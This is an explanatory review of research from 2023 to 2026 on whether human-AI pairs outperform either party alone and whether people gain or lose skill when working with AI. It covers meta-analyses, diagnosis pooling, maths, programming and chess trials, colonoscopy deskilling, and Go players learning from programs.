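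Rastogi and colleagues used these measures in a simulation in which a person and an AI each saw some of ten pieces of information. When the two shared little information, the best combination blended their answers in every case. When they shared most of it, the best combination more often used only one of their answers. Shared information also limits how long synergy can last as AI improves. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), synergy is possible only if the AI becomes good enough to help a person before it becomes good enough to replace one. The more information they share, the narrower the range of AI ability between those two points.

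### Complementarity potential and effect

A pair may fail because there was little to gain or because it wasted what there was. Hemmer and colleagues separated these two explanations. They start from the average loss, which may be an error rate or the size of the error in dollars, and define

complementarity potential = min(loss of the person, loss of the AI)

complementarity effect = min(loss of the person, loss of the AI) − loss of the pair

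Complementarity potential is the loss that the better of the two, human or machine, incurs when working alone. The complementarity effect is the amount of that loss the pair removes by working together. A positive effect means the pair does better than either would alone, which is the same as synergy.

They then split the potential into two components. The inherent component is what the pair could gain by using the overall weaker party's answer wherever that answer is better. The collaborative component is the loss that would remain even then, which the pair can remove only by finding a better answer than either party gave:

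inherent potential = average over cases of max(0, loss of the better party − loss of the weaker party)

collaborative potential = average over cases of min(loss of the person, loss of the AI)

"Better" and "weaker" refer to performance over the whole task. When the loss is an error rate, the collaborative potential is the share of cases that both the person and the machine get wrong, which is the same limit as before.

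In their example of 25 cases, the AI makes 13 errors and the person 15, and both are wrong on five. The AI makes fewer errors, so the potential is its 13. Eight of these are inherent, because the person had the right answer, and five are collaborative, because both were wrong. The pair makes nine errors when working together, so the effect is 13 − 9 = 4, or 31% of the potential.

| | Inherent | Collaborative | Total |
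|---|---|---|---|
| Potential | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| Effect | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The pair used the person's correct answer in three of the eight cases. It also solved three of the five cases that neither could solve alone, but got two wrong that the AI would have got right. Hemmer and colleagues subtract those two from the three, which leaves a collaborative effect of one. The term is a little misleading, since a negative collaborative effect may only mean that people overrode good advice.

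One of the clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed shows how a person and an AI can together reach an answer that neither gave alone, even in a yes-no task. Seven orthopaedists looked for fractures in spinal X-rays, first alone and then with an AI's answer. They changed to the right answer in 10 of the 14 judgements where they and the AI had both been wrong, but to a wrong answer in 16 of the 177 where both had been right. These changes introduced more errors than they corrected, but the orthopaedists still scored 88% with the AI's answer, compared with 79% alone and 78% for the AI.

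The potential is an upper bound on what a pair can achieve, not a forecast, because it assumes that a perfect answer is possible in every case. That is unrealistic for something like a house price. The potential is also largest when both parties are bad at the task, so a high value does not mean that the pairing is a good one.

### Private information and different mistakes

Hemmer and colleagues traced complementarity to differences in information and in ability, and tested each in an experiment. Participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and then gave a final one.

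In the first experiment, 101 people estimated the prices of 15 houses. They and the AI had data on each house's street, city, size and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. About half the participants also saw a photograph of each house, which the AI did not have.

In the other experiment, 144 people classified 15 distorted images from the collection that Steyvers and colleagues had used. One group worked with an ordinary image-recognition network. The other worked with a complementary AI, which the researchers had also trained on people's answers so that it would learn to correctly classify the images people found hard.

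| | Prices, no photo | Prices, photo | Images, ordinary AI | Images, complementary AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's error | $251,282 | $200,510 | 30.0% | 29.5% |
| AI's error | $163,080 | $163,080 | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| Pair's error | $160,095 | $148,009 | 24.7% | 14.6% |
| Complementarity effect | $2,985 | $15,071 | 1.9 points | 12.1 points |
| Error with perfect choices | $120,085 | $101,110 | 20.3% | 1.9% |
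| Inherent potential used | 34% | 45% | 58% | 89% |

"Perfect choices" means always using the better of the two answers. The pair's advantage over the AI was small and not statistically significant without the photograph, but it was significant with it. People who had the photograph also used a larger share of the inherent potential. On average, they judged better when to depart from the AI's estimate, although knowing something the AI did not could have made them overconfident.

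Even so, the photograph improved people's own estimates by about $51,000 but the human-AI pair's by only $12,000. The pair with the photograph gained $27,860 by moving towards better human estimates but lost $12,789 in other ways, mostly by making good AI estimates worse. Overall, the pair removed about 9% of the complementarity potential. The advantage also depended on the researchers' decision to withhold the photograph from the AI, since an AI that could interpret it might have needed less help.

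The effect was much larger in the image experiment. Both AIs got four of the 15 images wrong, but people were wrong on most of the same images as the ordinary AI. Even perfect choices between their own answers and that AI's would have left an error of 20.3%, so the pair's 24.7% was not far from its limit. With the complementary AI, either the person or the AI almost always had the right answer, and people usually recognised which. This is good evidence that two equally accurate AIs can differ greatly in how much they help a person.

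The experiment is weaker evidence that developers should train AI this way, because the researchers chose its 15 images so that the two AIs would score equally. On the full set of test images, the complementary AI was wrong 33.8% of the time and the ordinary one 26.7%. The chosen images also seem unusually favourable to the pairing of person and AI. If people were wrong on 30% of images, the complementary AI on 33.8%, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 10%, not 1.9%. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether, on an ordinary sample of images, the benefit of an AI that makes different mistakes from people would make up for its lower accuracy.

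### What the measures leave out

All these measures compare answers with a known correct one. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out that researchers can therefore calculate them only once that answer is known. A doctor deciding whether to trust an AI about today's patient has at best a record of earlier cases, which may no longer apply if the AI has changed since. For many tasks, such as writing a speech or choosing a company's strategy, no correct answer ever becomes available, and if judges rate the results instead, the measures depend on the judges' taste.

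The measures are also relative. A person who is right 30% of the time and an AI that is right 35% of the time would achieve synergy if together they were right 40% of the time, which might still be useless. Nobody can achieve synergy with a perfect AI, even though accepting its answers would always give the right answer.

The formulas also leave out the person's time. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, the pair beat the AI by five percentage points on beer reviews, or one extra correct answer in 20. Each review took about 17 seconds, so each extra correct answer took nearly six minutes of a person's time. Ferrario and colleagues want researchers to aim for "efficient complementarity", which takes into account the effort, training and monitoring needed for the gain.

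Responsibility is harder to express in a formula. A hospital may want a doctor to make the final decision so that somebody can answer for it, even if the doctor adds nothing to the AI's accuracy. Ferrario and colleagues suggest treating past synergy as one piece of evidence that a way of working is reliable. A patient deciding whether to accept a diagnosis could also reasonably ask whether the hospital had trained its doctors to recognise the AI's typical failures, whether it checked results for different groups of patients, and who was accountable for mistakes.

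## What experiments on joint performance found, 2024 to 2026

By 2024 researchers had run enough experiments on people, AI and the two together to estimate an average result by meta-analysis. This first requires putting every result on a common scale, such as Hedges' *g*. To calculate *g*, researchers divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary, and then correct for small samples. If people average 70 points with an AI and 65 without it, and the standard deviation is 10, *g* is about 0.5. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

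The analysis then averages these effects, giving more weight to the more precise ones. In their 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues assumed that the true effect varies between experiments. They also accounted for results that came from the same participants, so that an experiment with ten measures did not count as ten experiments.

### Gains over people and losses against the better party

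Vaccaro and colleagues started with 5,126 papers and kept 74, which reported 106 experiments and 370 effects. Every experiment measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the pair. People with AI did better than people alone, with a *g* of 0.64. But the pairs did worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone, with a *g* of −0.23. The director of the research centre behind the analysis called this "our most surprising finding", according to MIT Sloan.

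The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the pair outperformed both, with a synergy of 0.46. When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone, with a synergy of −0.54, but still beat unaided people by 0.74. Adding 0.74 and 0.54 suggests that the AI led unaided people by about 1.3 standard deviations. Using it therefore seems to have closed a little more than half of the gap. The sum is rough because the two averages come from experiments with different scales.

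The overall figure of −0.23 therefore reflects which tasks researchers chose. It is roughly what we would expect if the AI were better than people in 70% of the comparisons. With more tasks at which people were better, the average could have been positive even if people had used the AI in the same way.

*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) reports that in a study of skin diagnosis, non-experts deferred to the AI even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch its errors. This fits Vaccaro and colleagues' earlier suggestion that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

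Synergy also varied by type of task. It was −0.27 for decisions, in which people choose from a fixed set of options, and 0.19 for creation tasks, such as writing a text. The estimate for creation tasks is based on only 34 effects, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48, so the true value could be zero, but the difference between the two estimates was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think creation tasks show more synergy because they combine parts that need human insight with routine parts that an AI can fill in.

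In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave input and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate subtasks to the person and the AI in advance, as designers who used Fitts lists had tried to do. Those three had an average synergy of 0.22, but with so few results the true figure could easily be negative. Many more experiments tested whether showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer helped, and neither made a significant difference on average.

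### An update run by AI agents

In October 2026 Vaccaro and colleagues released results from AutoAnalysis, which covers only experiments with generative AI. Its studies hardly overlap with those of 2024.

| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| AI studied | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Gain over people alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
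| Effects behind that figure | 370 | 1,955 |
| Result against the better party | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Effects behind that figure | 370 | 171 |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues had suggested that using generative AI for creation tasks was especially promising for synergy. The update's average for generative AI was 0.12 lower than the average in the earlier analysis, but that difference could easily be chance, and the update mixes creation tasks with decisions. The 171 effects come from 54 experiments, and leaving out eight outliers changes the result from −0.35 to −0.20.

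The gain over people alone may be somewhat exaggerated. Smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when researchers don't publish small studies with disappointing results. A standard check found no sign of missing studies, but Vaccaro and colleagues say the check isn't conclusive.

Pairs did better on both measures when the person and the AI handled different subtasks, which agrees with the tentative evidence from the three experiments in the earlier analysis. This correlation doesn't show that dividing a task improves the result, because researchers may have divided only the tasks that split easily. Vaccaro and colleagues also tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, so they treat the finding as a hypothesis for controlled experiments to test.

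AI agents did nearly all the work of the review. Vaccaro and colleagues gave them 1,759 records from databases and earlier reviews. The agents then searched the papers that each qualifying paper cited and the papers that cited it, which produced 15,495 records. A screening agent read the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403 papers. A second agent read the full texts, accepted 420 and extracted the numbers. The process repeats on a schedule, so the published averages change as new papers appear.

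Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had an agent built on another company's model recheck 30 per stage. The agent agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions, and found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size. That is encouraging, but finding no errors in a sample of 30 papers doesn't rule out errors in as many as 10% of the full set.

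The findings about what makes pairs succeed may be less reliable than the two main averages, because they depend on how an agent classified each experiment. Deciding whether an experiment divided the labour is harder than copying a mean from a table. Macnamara (2026), commenting on a test of automated data extraction by Jansen and colleagues, notes that eight language models did in under an hour what would have taken a person more than 6,500 hours. Their accuracy ranged from high to low depending on the variable. Vaccaro and colleagues call for larger, independent audits that would cover these classifications.

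### Whether participants could learn when to trust the AI

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the first meta-analysis to see what participants had been able to learn. In a typical study, people judged about 30 items in a single session, without practice. Only ten of the 74 studies told participants whether their judgments were right. Thirty items without feedback give people little chance to learn where an unfamiliar AI fails.

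Berger and colleagues then compared synergy in studies with and without feedback:

| Conditions | Effects | Synergy (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

When the AI explained its answers, synergy was clearly negative if people had no feedback and positive if they did. Without explanations, feedback made no discernible difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can check how reliable the AI is. This is plausible, because a fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and people can learn to discount such explanations only if they find out the answer was wrong.

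But the evidence is only correlational. None of the 74 studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the comparison is between studies that also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. The interval for explanations with feedback includes zero, and only four of the ten studies with feedback used explanations, according to the supplement to Berger and colleagues' paper.

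One of the four is Bansal and colleagues' experiment, in which people and the AI were closely matched. That match would have made synergy easier to achieve even without feedback. Participants got feedback, but explanations did not significantly help them, which counts against the idea that feedback is what makes explanations useful.

Berger and colleagues repeated their analysis accounting for each factor from the original meta-analysis in turn, and the direction of the effect stayed the same. But one of those factors, relative ability, records only which party was better, not by how much.

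They found more direct evidence of learning in three studies that had published their data item by item. Over time, participants came to follow an AI that was better than they were, if they had informative signals to learn from. This learning reduces how far people working with the AI fall short of the AI alone. To achieve synergy, people would also have to learn to spot when the better AI is wrong.

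Feedback may be harder to provide outside the laboratory. A participant can see the correct label a second after classifying an image, but a doctor may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right. Berger and colleagues note that late or unreliable feedback hinders learning. In idw's summary of the study, *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026), the researchers suggest that chatbots could make personalised feedback easier to give, though it is still unclear whether the study's results apply to generative AI.

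Feedback is only one of the conditions that researchers have hardly varied. All 370 effects came from laboratory or online settings in which people did one task at a time, and in 283 of them the AI offered a single solution. Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, argue that this narrowness is part of the problem. By the "synergy gap" they mean the persistent shortfall between what pairs achieve and what they could achieve if they outperformed both members. They think researchers have concentrated on explanations, trust and interfaces, and they list six elements that designers should consider together:

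- the social and technical context, including who has a stake in the decision and how much time there is
- the designers' assumptions about how people make decisions, or ought to
- the people involved, with their expertise and preferences
- what the AI can do, and whether it adapts
- the interaction, such as whether the AI recommends an answer or criticises the person's own
- an evaluation that looks beyond accuracy, for example at whether people merely rubber-stamp the AI's answers

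The list came mainly from workshop discussions and a reading of the literature. Turchi and colleagues don't test whether designers who follow it get closer to synergy, and they don't say which element matters most. The list is useful mainly as a reminder of how little of the range the pooled averages cover.

### Pooling separate answers

In nearly all of these experiments, a person saw the AI's answer and then decided. Another method is to collect the two answers separately and combine them with a formula, as Steyvers and colleagues had done with distorted photographs. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) tried this on medical diagnosis, a much more open-ended task, in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*. They took 40,762 diagnoses that physicians had made of 2,133 written cases on an online training platform, without seeing the models' answers, and gave the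 same cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

Each physician could list several diagnoses in order of likelihood, and each model listed five. Zöller and colleagues matched different names for the same disease, then gave each diagnosis one point for first place, half a point for second and a third of a point for third. They weighted these points by how accurate the source had been on other cases. Suppose a physician lists pneumonia and then a blood clot in the lung, while a model of equal weight lists the clot and then heart failure. The clot gets 1.5 points, pneumonia one and heart failure half a point, so the clot ranks first even though the physician thought pneumonia was more likely.

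Four of the five models did better than the average physician, and the five models together outperformed 85% of physicians, but adding one physician's answer improved every model's results. Groups of several physicians and models were the most accurate. Adding either of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician.

The gains came from physicians and models making different mistakes. Depending on the model, its list omitted the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases. An individual physician had listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases, and groups of five physicians had listed it in more than half. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they seldom ranked the same wrong diagnosis first.

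These wrong answers scatter over thousands of possible diseases and collect few points each, while correct answers from different sources add up. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* is therefore inaccurate in saying that the mistakes "cancel each other out".

The improvement in a real clinic would probably be smaller. The platform's editors may have favoured instructive cases over common, simple ones, and Zöller and colleagues treat their result as an upper limit on the likely benefit. They used only written cases without images, and did not study whether a better diagnosis leads to better treatment.

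### Why revising the AI's answer is harder

A person who revises the AI's answer has to judge in each case how much weight to give it, whereas the formula consistently applied weights based on past performance. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models two ways people get this weighting wrong.

In their model, the person and the AI each have clues to the right answer, some of which may be the same. A person may treat the AI's view as independent and so count the shared clues twice. Suppose someone has four equally informative clues and is right 80% of the time, and the AI has only two of those four. The AI's advice contains nothing new, but a person who simply adds it to their own evidence gives those two clues double weight, and their accuracy falls to about 79%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* had shown that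 treating the AI's view as independent does not reduce accuracy when the two share no clues.

The other way is to give the AI too little weight. Kong and colleagues estimated both from an experiment in which 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-4o or a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. The help raised people's accuracy by 21 percentage points, but they gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight they should have. People working with GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o alone. In a simulation, giving the AI the right weight added 2.6 points with GPT-4o and almost nothing with Llama.

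The experiment provides little evidence about double counting because the overlap was fairly small. In the model, trusting the AI too little can help people who double-count shared clues, because discounting the AI's advice reduces the resulting error. Training people to trust the AI more could therefore make some of them less accurate.

Pooling deals well with the problem of trust but doesn't automatically prevent double counting. The diagnosis study added up the points, so models that shared a mistake reinforced each other. The models agreed with each other more than with physicians, particularly when the models were wrong, so a physician adds a more independent view. The models' shared mistakes may be why all five together were no better than the best one at putting the correct diagnosis first.

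The open-ended task also helped because, with thousands of possible diagnoses, a physician and a model that are both wrong usually give different answers, and a third opinion can settle the disagreement. On a yes-no question, they would both give the same wrong answer.

Pooling is not always practical, because somebody has to score enough past cases to set the weights, and the physician has to answer before seeing the model's list. If a hospital then gives the pooled list to the physician in charge as a recommendation, that physician must decide whether to accept it, which brings back the problem of weighing advice. Zöller and colleagues leave this for future experiments. They also suggest that it would be cheaper to ask for another physician's opinion only when the first one disagrees with the models or is unsure.

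### How far the results apply to newer models

All this evidence is older than its publication dates suggest. The 2024 meta-analysis covered studies published up to June 2023, and MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024) gives its own publication date as October 2024, 16 months later. The diagnosis study appeared in June 2025 but used models from early 2024 or before. Kong and colleagues' paper came out in November 2026, but its two models date from 2024. AutoAnalysis updates quickly but accepts only peer-reviewed papers, so journal and conference schedules delay its evidence too. The models it uses to read papers are far more capable than those in the diagnosis study.

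The effect sizes probably don't carry over to newer AI. As AI improves, it outperforms people on more tasks, and synergy was negative on such tasks in 2024. Gains over unaided people should grow at the same time, since AutoAnalysis found larger gains where the AI was stronger. An employer who compares staff with and without AI could therefore see results keep improving while the staff contribute less and less to them.

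Pooling should also help less with a stronger model. In the diagnosis study, it helped the best model least. If a model misses 34% of diagnoses and a physician knows a third of those, the physician could add the correct diagnosis in about 11% of cases. If a newer model missed only 10%, the same physician could do so in about 3%, and perhaps in fewer, because the cases the model still misses may be hard for people too.

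The findings about people's behaviour are more likely to last. In two sets of studies that barely overlapped and used very different kinds of AI, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. People still find it hard to judge when to rely on a machine after it improves, and it may get harder because they see fewer mistakes to learn from.

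## Whether people who work with AI gain or lose skill, 2023 to 2026

An experiment on joint performance measures what people achieve with the AI, so it can't show whether they are gaining or losing skill of their own. A loss of skill means something different in each of the three traditions. Engelbart counted training as part of the system he wanted to improve, so a user whose skill declines has lost some of their augmentation. Hybrid intelligence, as Dellermann and colleagues defined it, requires both the person and the machine to learn. Licklider's idea of symbiosis allows more dependence, since his example was a fig tree that can't reproduce without its insect.

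To measure the effect on skill, researchers take the AI away and compare people who have used it with people who have not:

effect on skill = P(person alone, after using AI) − P(person alone, after the same work without AI)

People's own skill can decline even when AI greatly improves their performance while they use it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, found that people's scores with AI systematically overestimated how well they later did on their own.

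Assisted scores can rise while skill falls. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compared students' results on maths problems that AI solves easily with their results on problems that it does not, before and after the release of ChatGPT. In unsupervised tests, students' odds of solving the first kind rose by 85% relative to the second, enough to take a student from 50% correct to about 65%. In supervised tests, their results on the first kind got worse relative to the second. The most likely explanation is that students had learned less and were using AI when unsupervised.

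### Tests after the AI is removed

The best-known experiment, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), took place at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Nearly a thousand students practised maths in four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost. Some had no AI, some had a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, and some had a tutor that used the same model, GPT-4, but gave hints prepared by teachers instead of solutions.

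During practice, grades were 48% higher with the chatbot than without AI, and 127% higher with the tutor. In a later exam without AI, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than students who had practiced without AI, while the tutor group showed no clear deficit. This is good evidence that design can prevent harm, but weaker evidence that the tutor taught anything extra, because the tutor group did not do detectably better in the exam despite its much higher practice grades.

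In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested adults online. Participants practised for a few minutes with or without GPT-5, which the researchers had supplied with the answers. The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone three more problems. In the first experiment, on fractions, people who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems, while the others solved 74%. But participants had to solve at least three practice problems to stay in the sample, and those with AI could do so by copying, so more people who were weak at fractions probably remained in that group. When the researchers instead screened people with a test before the practice, the gap shrank from 17 points to six.

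In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers, most of whom had been coding for at least seven years. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar programming library. Half had an AI assistant that could write the entire solution. All then took a quiz on the library without AI. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and scored much lower on the quiz.

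*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) is one large exception. The 211 undergraduates in the study had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. Students with access to AI knew more afterwards, and some of the advantage remained a week later. They also wrote better essays in the second session, when nobody had AI.

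All the scores below come from tests without AI.

| Experiment | Had used AI | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, fractions (second experiment) | 71% | 77% |
| Liu and colleagues, reading comprehension | 76% | 89% |
| Shen and Tamkin, programming quiz | 50% | 67% |
| Contractor and Reyes, same day | 63.5% | 56.3% |
| Contractor and Reyes, one week later | 53.9% | 50.0% |

### Why the results differ

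Whether people who work with AI gain or lose skill depends partly on whether they have reason to rush. Contractor and Reyes's students had little, because they had a fixed period to study and earned more if they did well. Those with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing and more of it reading and searching. Shen and Tamkin told their programmers to finish as fast as possible. Liu and colleagues paid a flat fee however many problems people solved. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, doubts that people paid this way had much reason to keep trying once the AI was gone. The comparison group earned the same fee but had not just lost a quick way to finish.

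What people asked the AI for also seems to matter. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, people who had mostly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the comparison group. Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns in how programmers used the assistant. Average quiz scores ranged from 65% to 86% for the patterns in which programmers asked for explanations or worked out the concepts, and from 24% to 39% for those in which they left the coding or debugging to the AI. Programmers who let the AI write the code and then asked it questions until they understood scored highest.

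These comparisons are suggestive at best, because people chose how to use the AI. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, people who had access to AI but said they never used it solved 89% of the final problems, 12 percentage points more than people without access. They are unlikely to have learned from an assistant they didn't use, so they were probably already more able or more motivated, even though the groups had scored similarly on a short test beforehand. The people who asked for hints may have been more able or motivated too. The groups are also very small. The 26 programmers with AI were divided among six patterns of use, and probably fewer than ten of Contractor and Reyes's students mainly had AI do the work for them.

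A 12-week chess trial avoids this problem by assigning the kind of help at random. Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani recruited 216 chess club members to train on a platform that gave automatic tips at important moments. Half the players also had a button for requesting more help. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* reports that players with the button improved by 30% and the others by 64%. The gap remained in tests some weeks later, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

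Players with the button also completed 24% fewer training games. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, that alone would have reduced 64% to about 49%, so they also seem to have learned less from each game. The losses came from asking for help with problems that were difficult but within the player's ability, while asking about trivial or hopeless positions did little harm.

This trial shows that a small change in when help arrives can halve the benefit, but not that AI made anyone worse at chess. Both groups had AI, and Glessmer notes that both improved more than club members who had not taken part, although that comparison wasn't randomized.

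AI can also comment on a person's own attempt. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) cites a trial by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by almost one standard deviation. The AI could not do the exercise for them, which may be why getting help did not mean getting less practice.

It is less clear who is most at risk. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting tool improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. That suggests people need some expertise to learn from an AI's drafts. But the law students in University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights* who had used AI earlier also did better on a later task without it. In the chess trial, stronger players were no better protected than beginners,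 though motivated players lost less.

Fan concludes that no study supports the claim that the population as a whole is either gaining or losing skill. The experiments are small and mostly short, and the companies with records of millions of conversations don't know what their users can do without AI. The longer trials also have conflicting results. In one by Barcaui, which Fan cites, students who had studied with ChatGPT scored 11 points lower on a surprise test 45 days later.

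### Endoscopists after three months with AI

Most of these people were learning something new. The most prominent evidence on whether experts lose skills they already have comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. A standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

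*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) followed 19 doctors, who had almost 28 years' experience on average, at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with examinations also done without AI in the three months after.

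| Examinations | Number | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, on days without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, on days with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But Poland also suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more people from their waiting lists, so the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

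Doctors using AI found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had before it arrived, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. This is odd if the only change was that doctors had got worse without AI, because Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 trials in which such software raised the detection rate by about eight points. A change in patients would explain the falls both with and without AI. A loss of attention might too, because the software can only mark what the doctor brings into view.

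If AI did cause the decline, doctors with decades of practice probably didn't forget how to recognise an adenoma within three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and focused when the AI was off. That might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but it would matter just as much to the patient. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, which is somewhat reassuring.

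The study also shows a weakness in the usual measure of augmentation. After AI arrived, detection was 22.4% without it and 25.3% with it, a gain of 2.9 points. But detection with AI was still 3.1 points lower than the same doctors had achieved before AI arrived. If using AI makes people worse at working without it, an experiment that recruits existing users will exaggerate the benefit, because their unaided scores have already fallen.

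Other evidence from colonoscopy suggests the opposite. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's findings "a reassuring signal". Budzyń and colleagues want randomised trials before anyone generalises from their result.

### What Go and chess players learned from stronger programs

AlphaGo's victories gave professional Go players new ideas, but these did not necessarily improve their play. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021 for signs of improvement. The researchers used a Go program stronger than any human to estimate the chance of winning after each move, and compared it with the chance after the moves the program would have made. This required generating 58 billion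 alternative game patterns.

The quality of play in Go had been fairly steady for 66 years and began to rise after AlphaGo's matches of 2016 and 2017, according to Scientific American. Players also tried more moves that nobody had recorded before. Before AlphaGo, new moves had on average contributed less to the quality of play than familiar ones, but afterward they became associated with better decisions. Shin and colleagues suggest that AI led players to abandon traditional strategies and explore new moves.

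The timing is persuasive, though the study can't rule out other causes. An AI also graded the play, so a player who had memorised the openings an AI plays most often would score higher without necessarily judging unfamiliar positions better. Still, since the programs beat everyone, playing more like them is probably an improvement.

Several conditions helped the professionals learn. They compete without AI, so a program's advice helps them only if they can remember or understand it. Between games, they could study its moves, try alternatives and see how the estimated chance of winning changed. They also knew enough to work out why a surprising move was good. The chess club members had a similar goal, but their button offered help when they should have been thinking.

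In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach such knowledge deliberately. They studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero represents each position as a long list of numbers. The researchers searched these representations for directions that separated the lines of play the program selected from worse ones, and treated each direction as a possible concept. They kept the concepts that were absent from human play and teachable, meaning that another program could learn them from examples.

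They then showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated the concepts. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* names the players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The published version of the research, summarised in *Humans learn new chess concepts from AlphaZero* (2025), reports that they learned the concepts. This shows that some of the world's best players can learn from the program in this way, but not that ordinary players would benefit. A team of researchers also had to turn what the program had learned into lessons, and AlphaZero learned nothing from the grandmasters in return.

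### Whether ability without the tool matters

All these tests assume that it matters what people can do without AI. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave a reason to doubt this in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember. To visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook, while Inga, whose memory is normal, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does the same job for Otto as memory does for Inga, and is therefore part of his mind. On this view, testing Otto without his notebook is like testing Inga after removing part of her brain.

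Clark applied the idea to AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025). He argued that people have always used outside resources to think, and that fears of mental decline are as old as Plato's complaint about writing. He saw the Go players as a sign that AI can expand human thinking, but he wanted people to become much better at judging when to trust it.

The argument has most force when the tool is nearly always available. If *a* is the share of the time that it is, then

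average performance = *a* × P(with AI) + (1 − *a*) × P(person alone)

Suppose someone scores 90% with AI, and their score without it falls from 70% to 50%. If the AI is available 99% of the time, their average drops only from 89.8% to 89.6%. If it is available half the time, their average drops from 80% to 70%. The Polish doctors were close to the second case, since they had AI for 53% of their later examinations and relied on their own skill for the other 47%. Even rare outages may matter if they come at dangerous moments.

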